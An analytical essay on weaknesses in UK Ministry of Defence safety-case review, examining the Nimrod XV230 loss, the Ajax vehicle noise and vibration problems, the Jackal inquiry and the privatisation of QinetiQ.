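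According to an account posted in the same PPRuNe thread, the ministry's own design standards did not allow fuel and hot air so close together. By the same account, the aircraft had never complied, and the ministry and manufacturer no longer had all the records of how they had cleared the original design. It is unclear who wrote this account, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, the team could have found the problem by comparing the bay with a standard the ministry had published.

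The ministry had the knowledge to ask most of these questions. Engineers at Kinloss knew that the bay had no fire suppression, and anyone could have found this out by looking. They also knew that Nimrods leaked fuel. Leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had become so familiar that people stopped treating them as warnings.

The ministry lacked the analysis of leaks and duct failures that the analysts it had lost might once have done. Baber told the inquest that in the months before the crash nobody had informed him of a rise in fuel leaks across the fleet, and he admitted that this was a "really serious failure". Of all the ministry's losses, the loss of this analysis is the most directly connected to the rating of H73, because estimating likelihood requires data on how often things go wrong.

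In November 2004 a section of the hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The safety case would not be finished for another four months, so the team still had time to reconsider H73 in light of the rupture. According to Human Factors 101, nobody considered what the incident meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case. People also failed to see that fuel leaks on Harrier and Tornado jets might be relevant to the Nimrod. Asking about XV227 did not require expertise the ministry had lost, only someone who remembered that it had an unresolved hazard involving the same duct.

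### Would a proper review have prevented the accident?

Haddon-Cave wrote that if the people who drew up the safety case had used proper skill, care and attention, they would have identified the fire risks and dealt with them, and the loss of XV230 "would have been avoided".

The first half of this claim is well supported. BAE Systems had already listed the cross-feed duct as a hazard, so a reviewer didn't have to notice it unaided, which is usually the hardest part of a review. The reviewer only had to insist that somebody finish assessing it. Finding the most likely source of the fuel would have been harder, because it meant working out how an overflow during refuelling could run down into the bay. However, keeping the duct cool, covered or out of use would have protected the aircraft wherever the fuel came from.

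It is less certain that the ministry would have dealt with the hazard. It would have had to spend money on an aircraft it planned to retire, or restrict its use while it was needed for two wars. Project teams in those years sometimes lacked the funds for modifications to improve airworthiness, and the RAF had dismissed the warnings of 1998. A reviewer who rated H73 as unacceptable might also have been dismissed. It therefore seems fair to say only that a proper review would probably have prevented the accident. The delay in replacing the Nimrod also contributed. Haddon-Cave thought that without it, XV230 would probably no longer have been flying by September 2006.

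The ministry's older and stronger engineering organisation might not have done better either. The duct had been in place since about 1969, and all three design flaws had been present since about 1989. Through the 1990s the Chief Engineer cross-examined the people in charge of each aircraft type, and in 1998 experienced inspectors reviewed the Nimrod's airworthiness. The fire risk remained despite these checks, which suggests that expertise alone was not enough to find it.

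However, the engineers of the 1990s did not have a list of the Nimrod's hazards that included H73. The safety case of the 2000s, which was designed to make people consider each hazard in turn, did identify it. The ministry would have had the best chance of catching the fault if it had combined those engineers with this method, but it never did so for the Nimrod.

A lack of money may also have played a part. After the accident the ministry commissioned a second Nimrod safety case. Consultants' fees for it came to more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101, over seven times the figure given for the first. A larger budget might have paid for tests and inspections that BAE Systems skipped, but the project team would have needed little money to read the reports the company did produce.

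### Individuals or the organisation?

Haddon-Cave called the production of the safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". Training and recruitment might fix incompetence, but they would do little about people who had the ability and did not use it, or who knowingly misled a customer.

His terms of reference required him to assess where responsibility lay, and he named ten people: three managers at BAE Systems, three members of the project team, two QinetiQ staff and the two heads of the Defence Logistics Organisation. But he also concluded that "organisational pressures, weaknesses and failures were a significant cause of the loss", and that they partly explained, but did not excuse, what Baber and Eagles had done.

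The evidence for organisational pressure is mostly about the demands on the two men's time. Baber had to deliver savings, support aircraft in two conflicts and keep the Nimrod flying past its planned retirement. His team also looked after the Battle of Britain Memorial Flight, the RAF's collection of historic aircraft. A former head of engineering policy called a job like Baber's "one hell of a juggling act". Eagles was preoccupied with negotiating support contracts. The letter Baber received in November 2003, delegating his authority to him, put great emphasis on the organisation's change programme and covered airworthiness in the last of its 31 paragraphs.

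This is good evidence that the ministry had taught its project leaders to put other things first, but weaker evidence that they had no choice. The work took four years, and even a busy official can refuse to sign a document until somebody has read it.

Baber in particular had expertise, as a qualified aeronautical engineer with a growing reputation in airworthiness regulation. The RAF adopted the set of competences he had drawn up. In December 2004, during the third phase of the safety case, some officials wanted to abolish the airworthiness committee he had reported to. He wrote to defend it, arguing that airworthiness "should have primacy in all that we do". In summer 2006, shortly before the accident, the ministry made him its first Director Air Safety.

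On this evidence, the critics who stress inattention have a strong case. The ministry had at least one person who could have judged the safety case well, and he had signed for the safety of the aircraft, but his team passed the work to someone less able to do it. The ministry still failed to act as an intelligent customer, but a headcount or a register of qualifications would not have revealed that failure.

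The organisational explanation can partly account for this. A team with several experienced airworthiness engineers could have given the safety case to one of them while Baber dealt with the budget. An engineer above him might have asked to see the open hazards. With fewer experienced people, the ministry depended more on each of them and had less protection when one was occupied with other work.

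Haddon-Cave did not apply his two explanations quite evenly. He excused the officers above Baber for failing to supervise him, because one of them had too many project teams to watch and the reforms had deliberately left team leaders without close supervision. He criticised Baber for failing to supervise the safety case, although Baber worked under the same reforms and also had too much to do. Unlike those officers, Baber held a personal delegation for this aircraft, and his team signed off the work, but it is still hard to say how far the reforms and workload should excuse a failure to supervise.

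The coroner said the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave rejected this. He thought the fundamental problems were structure, culture and procedure, not indifference.

Pressure inside the ministry cannot explain all the failures. BAE Systems and QinetiQ did not work to the Defence Logistics Organisation's 20% savings target, and Haddon-Cave judged their work as harshly as the project team's. At most, the ministry's troubles explain why nobody there noticed the flaws in the contractors' work. Railway companies had similar problems without the ministry's reorganisations. A former inspector of railways told Lord Cullen's inquiry that auditors concentrated on paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

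A comparison with other aircraft would help to separate the individual and organisational explanations. If project teams under the same pressure had produced sound safety cases, the individuals on the Nimrod would look more to blame. Haddon-Cave found many of the same faults in military safety cases generally, including outside authors who might never have examined the aircraft. This favours the organisational explanation, but he did not count how many cases were good or bad. There was also no set of compulsory safety cases from before the cuts to compare them with.

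### QinetiQ's interest and the companies' replies

Another objection is that QinetiQ failed because of its commercial position, not a lack of skill. An adviser that wants more work from a project team has a reason not to delay the team with awkward findings, and a fixed fee may not cover the cost of reading thousands of lines of analysis.

QinetiQ probably had the skill, or could have found it. In October 2007, a year after the accident, it produced a safety review of the Nimrod's fuel system that even commented on the debilitating effect of constant reorganisation on the people who serviced the aircraft. So it could presumably have asked useful questions about fuel and hot pipes three years earlier.

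The evidence for a commercial motive is weaker. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant", and recommended that the ministry address flaws in its relationships with QinetiQ and BAE Systems. But QinetiQ's staff may have been lax because they shared the general belief that the Nimrod was safe, or because they thought somebody else was doing the detailed check. The confusion over their role would have encouraged that second belief. The project team also failed to read the reports properly, though it had no obvious commercial interest in a quick approval.

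The companies said little on the day the Review appeared. BAE Systems replied that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. QinetiQ said it wanted time to study the report before responding in detail, and promised to learn from it.

BAE Systems had a point about the physical cause, at least regarding the fuel, because the wreckage was gone and Haddon-Cave himself ranked several possible sources. But its statement does not answer the criticism of the safety case. The company had left hazard H73 unassessed in 2004, whether or not that hazard destroyed XV230 over Afghanistan two years later.

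### When did the decline begin?

Haddon-Cave traced the ministry's loss of attention to airworthiness to the Strategic Defence Review of 1998. Some critics, several of whom write as former insiders, think it began at least ten years earlier.

The fullest version of their case is on an unsigned website, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*. It traces the systemic failures to a policy that the RAF's supply organisation developed in 1987 and issued in January 1988. The critics argue that under this policy the ministry ran down its system for maintaining airworthiness to save money. They also say that the Chief Engineer's organisation received regular warnings in internal audits and reports throughout the 1990s, and that Haddon-Cave received this evidence but left it out of his review.

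In the PPRuNe discussion *Haddon-Cave, Airworthiness, Sea King et al (merged)*, a contributor who had read airworthiness reviews of the Chinook from 1992 and the Nimrod from 1998 concluded that the decline was under way during what Haddon-Cave called the "golden period". Another contributor recalled that in 1992 an RAF supply office refused a request for money to investigate cracks in equipment on Hercules transport aircraft, on the grounds that "this is old equipment and reliability improves with age". If the quotation is accurate, the office made the same mistake that people later made about the Nimrod.

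These sources are weaker than the Review. Most are anonymous, and some of the writers had been in dispute with the ministry for years. The sources also describe too little of the 1987 policy for a reader to judge what it changed. Still, parts of their case are consistent with better-documented facts, such as the ministry's shortage of engineers in 1988 and the Nimrod inspectors' warning ten years later.

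Some critics also question the Review's independence. The London Review of Books noted that it had no statutory powers and worked from ministry premises. This may have limited the evidence Haddon-Cave could obtain, but it did not soften his findings on the ministry, and the critics accuse him of ignoring evidence he already had.

If the loss of expertise began earlier, some of the blame would shift from the two officers who ran the Defence Logistics Organisation to the engineers who came before them. An earlier start would do little to weaken the argument that lost expertise mattered, and might strengthen it, because the loss would have had more time to take effect. It would not excuse anyone for signing off reports in 2004 without reading them.

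One of the critics' examples points to a different problem. According to a PPRuNe post from April 2010, specialists at Boscombe Down, the ministry's aircraft test centre, gave safety advice about the Chinook in 1993 and senior officials overruled it. The post argues that most of the damage happened while the people who later became part of QinetiQ still worked for the ministry. In that case the ministry had skilled engineers but gave them too little authority, so keeping more of them would not have been enough.

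The critics also judge Baber less harshly than Haddon-Cave did. They argue that the regulations already required continuous work on a Nimrod safety case, and that Baber should have inherited this work when he took over the team. He found none in progress and commissioned some. In the critics' view, however badly his team then managed it, he did more to meet his legal obligations than predecessors whom the Review did not criticise.

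## Is there evidence of weak safety review beyond Nimrod?

Three documents from the years when the Nimrod project team was preparing its safety case suggest that other teams had some of the same problems. The best later evidence comes from the Army's Ajax armoured vehicle. Officials signed its safety case despite doubts among the ministry's own scientists.

### Three reports from 2002 to 2005

In December 2002 the consultancy Advantage Technical Consulting reviewed how the whole ministry managed equipment safety. Haddon-Cave quotes the main findings in *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*. Project teams felt that nobody told them early enough, or with enough authority, who had to do what about safety. The teams and the people who used and maintained the equipment often had separate safety systems, which were sometimes inconsistent.

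The consultants also found that people disagreed about what an independent safety adviser (ISA) was for, and about whether the "A" stood for adviser, assessor, assurer or auditor. The advisers' independence varied, as did the rules on whether a project needed one. The consultants blamed this largely on resources and asked for a clear policy. The confusion over QinetiQ's role on the Nimrod was therefore part of a wider problem that the ministry already knew about.

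The Defence Logistics Organisation's safety report for 2003 named lack of resources as the most significant risk to safety and environmental performance. It also recorded that leaders of aircraft project teams believed continued pressure on funding could affect safety in the medium to longer term. The report said that the new emphasis on managing hazards let teams target safety problems much better. The Nimrod's hazard database, which had many unfinished entries, did not support this claim.

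In January 2005 the Defence Aviation Safety Centre reported on airworthiness rules and delegations in all three services. It found that successive reorganisations, including the growing role of industry, had made the rules and delegations convoluted and easy to misunderstand. In response, the ministry set up a safety management branch and a register of strategic risks. It also asked a study team to consider a larger change, the creation of a single military aviation authority. In December 2005 the team recommended a "virtual" authority whose parts could be in different places, although it wanted two of them brought together. The ministry did not bring those two together until April 2008.

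None of these reports tested a safety case. The consultants examined processes, the DLO report gathered the opinions of managers who had reason to want more money, and the 2005 review dealt with rules and lines of authority. Together they are good evidence that unclear roles and scarce resources were common, but they do not show how many other safety cases were as poor as the Nimrod's.

### The evidence for Ajax

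Ajax is a family of six types of tracked armoured vehicle. General Dynamics Land Systems UK won the design contract in 2010 and the contract to build 589 vehicles in 2014, before it had finished the design. Soldiers who tested the vehicles from 2019 onward reported heavy vibration and, later, hearing problems.

Two inquiries examined what the ministry did about this. David King, the ministry's director of health, safety and environmental protection, led the internal *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (Ministry of Defence, 2021). His team gathered its evidence in little more than three weeks. Clive Sheldon, a barrister, then spent a year examining how news of the problems had passed through the ministry. His *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (2023) did not judge the conduct of General Dynamics, and neither inquiry set out to blame individuals.

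The Ajax safety case had three parts. Part 1 set the safety requirements. In Part 2, General Dynamics and DE&S certified that the design was safe. In Part 3, DE&S and the Army certified that soldiers could operate the vehicle safely.

General Dynamics and DE&S signed Part 2 in December 2019, but only with a qualification that Sheldon describes as unusual. They lacked the evidence to show fully that the vehicle was safe by design, so they argued that it would be safe to operate if crews kept to certain limits.

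The noise and vibration limits came from a calculator that General Dynamics supplied. It used conditions such as speed and terrain to work out the longest time a person could safely spend in the vehicle. It was based on a fairly small set of data, most of it from the company, and left out some sources of noise and vibration. The ministry was therefore relying on the manufacturer's figures to protect soldiers, even though the manufacturer had not shown that the vehicle was safe.

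Small errors in a calculator like this matter a great deal because decibels are logarithmic. Every extra 3 decibels doubles the sound energy and halves the permitted exposure time. The legal limit for noise at the ear is 87 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day. King's team found maximum levels of around 117 decibels in the vehicles, at which someone without hearing protection would use up the day's allowance in about 30 seconds.

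Almost everything then depends on the headset. The figures below are illustrative and assume a constant 117 decibels in the vehicle.

| Noise the headset blocks | Level at the ear | Permitted time per day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 decibels | 87 decibels | 8 hours |
| 27 decibels | 90 decibels | 4 hours |
| 24 decibels | 93 decibels | 2 hours |
| 21 decibels | 96 decibels | 1 hour |

Part 2 of the safety case assumed that the Army's standard headset would block enough noise. But the Army did not class the headset as protective equipment, and the way it worked with the vehicle's intercom added to the noise at the ear. If the calculator used to limit soldiers' time in the vehicle overestimated the headset's noise reduction by 6 decibels, it would allow them to stay four times too long. DE&S and the ministry's digital branch were unsure which of them had to check that General Dynamics had integrated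 the headset properly.

DE&S put the company's evidence through its own verification process, whereas the Nimrod team barely read what it received. But King found that programme staff in DE&S and the Army did not know enough about noise and vibration to have a deep understanding of how to manage them. The contract added to the problem because it set no detailed design limits and only required the vehicles to comply with the general regulations on noise and vibration at work.

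DE&S could also have measured the noise and vibration directly. In December 2019 General Dynamics acknowledged that the vehicles needed instruments to do this, but King's team saw no evidence that the company ever fitted any. When the ministry published King's findings, a minister told Parliament that nobody had independently assured the company's calculations (Parallel Parliament, 2021).

### What happened to the warnings

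Several groups with relevant knowledge raised concerns. The main ones included the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which is the ministry's scientific agency, and the Army's Armoured Trials and Development Unit, whose soldiers drove the vehicles.

| Date | Who raised the concern | What they reported | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | DE&S | Vibration was high and the design needed an upgrade | King saw no sign of an engineering fix while soldiers were exposed |
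| Late 2019 | Trials unit | Vibration exceeded the legal limit on the first three days | The unit asked for instruments and a rapid engineering solution, and apparently got neither |
| January 2020 | Dstl | The calculator might underestimate noise and vibration | DE&S still issued the safety advice that allowed trials in March |
| February 2020 | Trials unit's commanding officer | Nobody had verified the company's data | He accepted extra controls and the trials began |
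| May 2020 | Land safety regulator | "Serious Safety Concerns with AJAX" | The regulator withdrew its report within days |
| September 2020 | Institute of Naval Medicine | The top speed should fall from 30 to 20 km/h | Nobody imposed the lower limit at the time |
| September 2020 | Dstl | An error in the calculator had exposed crews to much more noise | The Household Cavalry kept training until November |

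In his letter, the commanding officer called relying on "unverified GD data and calculator" unethical and said he had no confidence in the company's record of providing safety information. He later accepted advice from the DE&S official responsible for safety that crews could operate the vehicles safely using procedural controls and the same calculator he had objected to. He did get one real safeguard, which let crews stop a trial if they thought they had symptoms.

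Four soldiers reported possible vibration symptoms on 9 July 2020, and a fifth the next day. Three more reported possible hearing loss in August. DE&S and the Army signed Part 3 of the safety case that summer (Sheldon gives July and King gives August), which allowed the Household Cavalry Regiment to start training on Ajax in September. The ministry banned driving on 9 November, allowed limited trials again early in 2021, and stopped all its own driving that June.

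By December 2021 the ministry had counted 310 people exposed to noise and vibration from Ajax vehicles. Doctors had recommended long-term limits on noise exposure for 11 of them, four of whom had developed hearing problems while working on the vehicles. King could not establish that Ajax had caused the hearing loss.

These warnings failed partly because of how they were passed on. King found that DE&S had not accurately passed on the opinions of Dstl and other experts to the Army. According to Sheldon, DE&S discouraged Dstl's scientists from sharing technical concerns directly with the Army's safety team. That team had its own doubts and took them to the land safety regulator, whose staff wrote the report of May 2020. The regulator withdrew the report because of concerns about the quality of the evidence and a lack of consultation. In any case, the regulator had no power to approve or reject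 the safety case.

DE&S also had conflicting evidence. The company's crews firmly denied having the problems that soldiers reported, and none had logged a noise or vibration complaint in the company's reporting system. Crews who drive for shorter periods or in easier conditions may notice less. King still judged that DE&S and the Army had enough evidence to stop, but both had asked for more data instead. Asking for more data is normally what a good reviewer does, but here soldiers stayed in the vehicles while the ministry waited.

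In the ministry's defence, trials are meant to find faults, and the pandemic made both trials and communication harder. But a trial without instruments relies on the crew to detect the hazard. This defence is also weaker for the Household Cavalry, who were training for service on vehicles the ministry had already accepted.

### Did the ministry lack knowledge or time?

King found that the people running the programme lacked knowledge of noise and vibration, and that the programme had too few senior health and safety professionals. But the ministry had specialists elsewhere. Dstl had advised the programme since 2018, and the Army had an environmental monitoring team with considerable expertise. The Army mostly took its questions to Dstl and the DE&S project team rather than to its own specialists. King suggested that this might be partly because the Army had closed its working group on noise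 and vibration in 2018.

The loss of such a group fits the pattern of earlier cuts, in which the ministry removed bodies that produced nothing visible day to day. The ministry lost a way of finding its experts, although the experts were still there.

A shortage of time also contributed. The programme's own reports listed the number of suitably qualified and experienced people at both DE&S and General Dynamics as a constraint. The teams had grown by autumn 2020 but still had to deal with safety issues one after another. The Army's programme had five heads between 2010 and 2021, and the DE&S official responsible for safety was replaced three times. Each newcomer had to learn the reasons for earlier decisions.

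The Army also wanted its first usable vehicles by July 2020 and treated that date as fixed. In July 2019 its programme director put the chance of meeting even a reduced version of the target at 30%, and by September at 10%. Reports to head office described the target as challenging but achievable. Sheldon concluded that the focus on the date had led to compromises on safety and had influenced decisions to continue trials.

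Officials may never read a warning because they are overworked, or they may read it, understand it and carry on because they have a deadline. An extra engineer could help with the first problem. The record on Ajax includes both, but DE&S clearly knew of Dstl's concern about the calculator before it allowed the trials of March 2020.

*When complicated governance meets complex reality* (2026), an article in *Safety Science*, uses Ajax to argue for a further explanation. It contends that approval systems designed for complicated equipment can fail when hazards emerge from interactions between its parts, and may give too little weight to users' experience. The noise at a soldier's ear fits this description well, because it depended on the vehicle, the headset and the intercom together. King found that nobody had treated them as a single system from the outset. But the argument does not explain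 why officials carried on after Dstl had questioned the calculator.

### The injuries of November 2025

By January 2023 the ministry believed it had found a workable solution to the noise and vibration, and the vehicles had passed trials with soldiers. That July, the minister Cartlidge (2023) reported in *Ajax Lessons Learned Review* that the ministry had fully accepted 15 of Sheldon's 24 recommendations and accepted the other nine in principle. It fully accepted all four recommendations about the relationship between DE&S and Dstl, but only two of the eight about sharing information and passing problems upwards.

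The ministry declared Ajax ready for operational use on 6 November 2025. Days later, soldiers fell ill during Exercise Titan Storm and the Army suspended use of the vehicles. The UK Defence Journal reports that the Public Accounts Committee counted 33 soldiers with symptoms, but the journal's article *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures* gives 35.

Luke Pollard, the minister responsible, said senior officials had told him beforehand that the vehicle was "demonstrably safe". A ministerial review found that their advice had left out much of the safety risk already known inside the programme, particularly vibration-related injuries. Pollard said in Civil Service World's *‘Angry is an understatement’* that people had raised problems, but these had not reached the right level. The head of the programme lost the post.

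The technical investigations reached more favourable conclusions about Ajax. Pollard (2026) told Parliament in April that Army investigators had attributed the symptoms to a combination of factors. A panel of 51 experts agreed that the vehicle was safe when soldiers operated and maintained it within its limits, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament. The Public Accounts Committee objected that the ministry had unrealistic expectations of how soldiers could operate Ajax safely while the underlying noise and vibration remained.

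The experts and the committee could both be right, because a vehicle can be safe within its limits even if those limits are too hard to follow in the field. The 2019 safety case already had this weakness, since it depended on crews following limits because nobody could fully show that the design was safe. Whoever reviews such a case needs to know what crews do on a long exercise, in bad weather, with worn tracks, and soldiers and maintainers know this best.

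On 30 November 2026 the ministry published a further review by Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the government's Infrastructure and Projects Authority. He found that the ministry had declared Ajax ready too early. He also found serious failures in quality, safety, assurance and listening to soldiers, but no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers, according to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026). Simcock cited optimism bias and poor communication, and Sheldon had criticised over-optimistic reporting three years earlier.

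The ministry also added £2.2 billion to the programme's budget, mainly to maintain and operate the vehicles, bringing the total cost to £8.5 billion (Lynch, 2026, *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*). Some of the money is for improvements such as an automatic track tensioner, if trials succeed. In 2021, King's team had listed track tension among the sources of noise and vibration. Limited training has resumed.

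The 2025 episode is weaker evidence about how safety cases were reviewed than the 2020 trials, because its published findings are mainly about what officials told ministers. But in both cases, people who knew about the risk failed to inform the decision-makers.

### The Jackal inquiry

An accident in another Army vehicle exposed a gap in the system for checking safety cases. On 29 January 2019 Staff Sergeant John McKelvie, a reservist, was learning to drive a Jackal patrol vehicle off-road in Yorkshire. The vehicle lost traction on a steep climb and rolled backwards and then down the hill, killing him. The ministry published its service inquiry, a formal military investigation, in January 2021.

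King reported that this inquiry had found the same weaknesses in regulation that he saw on Ajax. The land safety regulator required a safety case and prescribed its structure, but had no part in approving it. No one certified specially designed military land vehicles, whereas aircraft and ships needed independent certification.

The inquiry's recommendations reported by Forces News mostly concern driver training and emergency arrangements. The Health and Safety Executive later issued the ministry with a Crown Censure, which it uses because it cannot prosecute a government body, according to its *Crown Censure issued following death of soldier*. None of this shows that a reviewer misjudged the Jackal's safety case. But the inquiry did identify a missing check, and the ministry's Ajax programme was running without the same check at the time.

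### Knowledge, authority or time

These cases come from inquiries, and the Defence Accident Investigation Branch says the ministry holds service inquiries only after serious harm or loss. If an engineer finds a flaw in a safety case and the contractor fixes it, no inquiry follows. The ministry's refusal to put the Chinook Mk3 into service is well documented mainly because eight expensive helicopters could not be used and auditors investigated the cost.

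The number of inquiries is weak evidence of how often reviews fail. Suppose the ministry has 500 safety cases and every serious accident leads to an inquiry. There would be five inquiries if reviewers misjudged 25 of the cases and one in five of those led to a serious accident, but also if they misjudged 125 and one in 25 did.

The inquiries are more useful for comparing explanations. A review can fail because nobody involved knew enough, or because someone did but lacked the authority or the time to act.

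| Case | Nobody knew enough | Someone knew but lacked authority | Someone knew but lacked time | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod safety case, 2001–05 | Weak: engineers at the base knew about the leaks and the lack of fire suppression | Weak: the team leader had both expertise and authority | Fairly strong: he and his deputy were busy with other work | Time, together with inattention |
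| Ajax trials, 2019–21 | Partly true of DE&S and Army programme staff, but not of Dstl | Strong: Dstl could only advise, and the regulator could not reject the case | Moderate: too few qualified staff, frequent changes of post and a fixed date | Authority |
| Ajax readiness decision, 2025 | Weak: people in the programme had raised the risks | Fairly strong: their concerns did not reach ministers | Unclear | Authority |
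| Jackal, 2019 | Unclear | Some support: the regulator had no role in approving the case | Unclear | None clearly |

On Ajax, different people had different parts of what a good review needed, although the table applies each explanation to a whole organisation. Dstl's scientists knew enough to doubt the calculator but could not stop a trial. The trials unit's commanding officer could formally refuse to carry the risk, but he lacked the scientists' expertise and did not use that route until June 2021. DE&S, which stood between the scientists and the Army, was also responsible for delivering the vehicles.

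More specialists at Dstl would not have changed this, but an engineer inside DE&S who understood vibration might have recognised that the scientists' objection was serious and refused to sign. Without such an engineer, the ministry needed to give the scientists' advice directly to the officers whose soldiers would be driving.

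## Can a ministry buy in the judgement it lacks?

The Ajax programme staff in DE&S knew too little about vibration to challenge the manufacturer's calculator, but they could have hired someone who knew more. A project team might need such a specialist for only a few months in ten years. Hiring expertise when it is needed looks like the obvious remedy for a ministry that has lost engineers and struggles to recruit more. The MoD has sold most of its research agency and hired it back as an adviser, planned to have a company run DE&S, and signed a ten-year contract for engineering support.

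### The argument for hiring

A firm with many customers can keep a vibration specialist busy all year, which a single project team cannot. The specialist sees more kinds of equipment, and more kinds of failure, than an engineer who spends a career on one vehicle. The ministry also pays for the specialist only while the work lasts.

Private firms can also pay more. *Review of Acquisition for the Secretary of State for Defence* (Gray, 2009), an independent report on how the ministry bought equipment, found that DE&S paid its project managers and financial controllers less than private companies did. One senior official said the ministry's pay scales made it impossible to hire people with the skills needed in that official's field. Gray thought saving on salaries was a false economy when DE&S was spending about £14 billion a year.

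Hartley (2023), a defence economist who has been a QinetiQ Visiting Fellow, argues more generally in *The Case for Markets in Defence* that an in-house department is a monopoly. No rival can take its work and it cannot go bankrupt, so its staff have little reason to become more efficient. By the late 1980s the ministry was claiming savings of about £50 million a year from contracting out. It also reported savings of 20 to 30% on some work that stayed in-house, apparently because the staff had to compete for it.

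Hartley warns that these savings may partly reflect changes in quality, and may not last when a contract comes up for renewal. Much of the early contracting was for cleaning, laundry and catering. Officials can judge that work more easily than an engineer's advice, because they may not find out for years whether the advice was sound.

The economic theory also gives reasons to keep some work in-house. Buying has "transaction costs", which include finding a supplier, negotiating a contract and enforcing it. These costs tend to be high when the work needs assets or skills with little value elsewhere, and it can then be cheaper for an organisation to do the work itself. An acoustics specialist can also work for car makers and airports, but few other employers would pay for detailed knowledge of how the hot-air ducts on one old type of aircraft fail. By this reasoning, the ministry should bring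 in the acoustics specialist on contract and keep the duct expert on its staff.

By 1994, Shiffner and Mason had heard the argument that the intelligent customer role should be contracted out because industry was "much better at it than us". They replied mainly that a company keeps only the expertise it can fully use, and that it serves its own interests. They expected firms with thin profit margins to exploit any weakness in the customer. Suppliers had sold the Navy far more spare parts than it needed, because the MoD could not question the recommended stock levels. The excess came to light after the Navy put its engineers and stock managers in the same organisation.

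That example is a good reason not to rely on a supplier's advice about its own products, but a weaker reason not to hire an independent consultant, who would have had no spares to sell. The point about keeping expertise applies to consultants too. If the MoD is the only customer for a skill, it will probably have to pay for the specialist all year round, whoever employs them.

Shiffner and Mason accepted that having contractors support equipment might be right in some fields, provided that the Navy first weighed the loss of its own expertise. According to Hartley, French policy is based on the assumption that the loss of a skill is very long-term and that regaining it costs more than outsourcing initially saved.

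### Selling the government's scientists

Until 2001 the ministry got most of its technical advice from the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA), which it owned. DERA advised on buying equipment, tested it and did research. According to the National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007), the ministry cut its research budget by more than 40% in real terms between 1992 and 1998, and DERA could not easily maintain its range of skills on what was left. Lewis Moonie, a defence minister, told MPs (Hansard, 2000) that the fall in DERA's funding largely reflected the transfer of risk to prime contractors. Handing design to industry had therefore reduced the work of the government's scientists as well as that of its project engineers.

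DERA's managers proposed bringing in private investors so that the agency could find other customers. The ministry relied on their advice about selling the agency that advised it, but the National Audit Office noted that the managers might profit personally and that the ministry never validated their case. When the company joined the stock market in 2006, its ten most senior managers held shares worth £107 million, for which they had paid £537,250. This doesn't mean their advice was wrong, and the chief executive said he had warned that a private equity investor might make managers rich.

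The ministry first planned to privatise nearly all of DERA, but changed its mind after objections, particularly from the US Department of Defense. The government's final decision, in a written answer in Hansard (2000), kept just under 3,000 of about 12,000 staff in the MoD. They became Dstl, which was to provide an overview of defence science and "in-house impartial advice", and to manage research with other countries. Dstl also kept the most sensitive work, such as defence against chemical and biological weapons, and most of the analysts whose models supported purchasing decisions.

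The other three-quarters of the staff went to QinetiQ, along with the test ranges and the job of evaluating equipment. The government expected the company to remain the ministry's largest source of independent technical advice. The ministry had kept people who could take a broad view of a subject, but many of those who had tested equipment and seen it fail now worked for QinetiQ.

Parliament was sceptical of the sell-off. Sir Michael Spicer, an MP with a DERA site in his constituency, argued that a state must have its own means of knowing "what is going on and what is coming up in defence technology". He suspected that the sell-off was a disguised cut of 75% in the nation's ability to evaluate equipment. He exaggerated, because most of the scientists kept working for the ministry under contract. The House of Commons Defence Committee concluded that the risks far outweighed the benefits. According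 to Public Finance's *MPs slam revised plans for defence research sell-off* (2000), the committee also warned that the plans relied on a "wing and a prayer".

The ministry had foreseen that QinetiQ might advise it on equipment that QinetiQ was also helping to supply. It did not let defence manufacturers bid for a stake in the company, and barred QinetiQ from manufacturing until April 2008. QinetiQ had to report every potential conflict of interest and propose a "firewall", which usually meant separate teams, computers and files. The ministry could make QinetiQ withdraw from a bid if a firewall would not work and nobody else could give independent advice.

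QinetiQ reported more than 310 potential conflicts of interest in the five years to June 2006. The ministry decided that 43% were real and needed a firewall. QinetiQ dropped the commercial work in another 21%. The National Audit Office thought the system appeared to be working as intended. But nobody independently checked that the firewalls worked, apart from a committee of QinetiQ's own board, which a ministry official observed. The ministry relied on its regular contact with the company, its legal rights and QinetiQ's concern for its reputation. In 2006 it asked its internal auditors to examine the system.

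The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report* warned that conflicts could become more common and more serious once QinetiQ was free to manufacture. It also raised the problem of price, because QinetiQ had a 25-year contract to run the test ranges and no other company could do the work. The National Audit Office advised the ministry to act as an "intelligent customer" when the two sides renegotiated the price every five years, and that would require some of the knowledge the ministry had sold.

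Firewalls do not stop an adviser from wanting to please the client. QinetiQ did not make the Nimrod, yet it approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports. *Challenges for MoD ISAs* (David, 2012), a set of slides on independent safety advisers, cites the Nimrod Review's finding that QinetiQ was anxious to stay on good terms with the project team and not lose business. Dstl, a public body, questioned the Ajax calculator when DE&S and the Army wanted trials to go ahead. Two cases are too few to show that public advisers are more candid, and Dstl's questions did not stop the trials.

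### A company to run DE&S

Gray's review went much further and recommended turning DE&S into a "Go-Co", an organisation that the government owns and a private company runs. The projects Gray studied were, on average, due to finish about five years late and cost 40% more than planned. The private company could pay market salaries and bring in better financial systems. It would also put a price on every change to a requirement, making it harder for the armed forces to keep altering what they wanted.

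Gray compared DE&S with British Airways, which could run a competition for a $5 billion aircraft order with about 20 people and choose a winner within 12 months. He doubted that military purchases were so different, but for safety they often are. Airlines buy certified airliners that other airlines usually fly too. The MoD is often the first customer for a design, and sometimes the only one, so it cannot rely as much on other people's checks.

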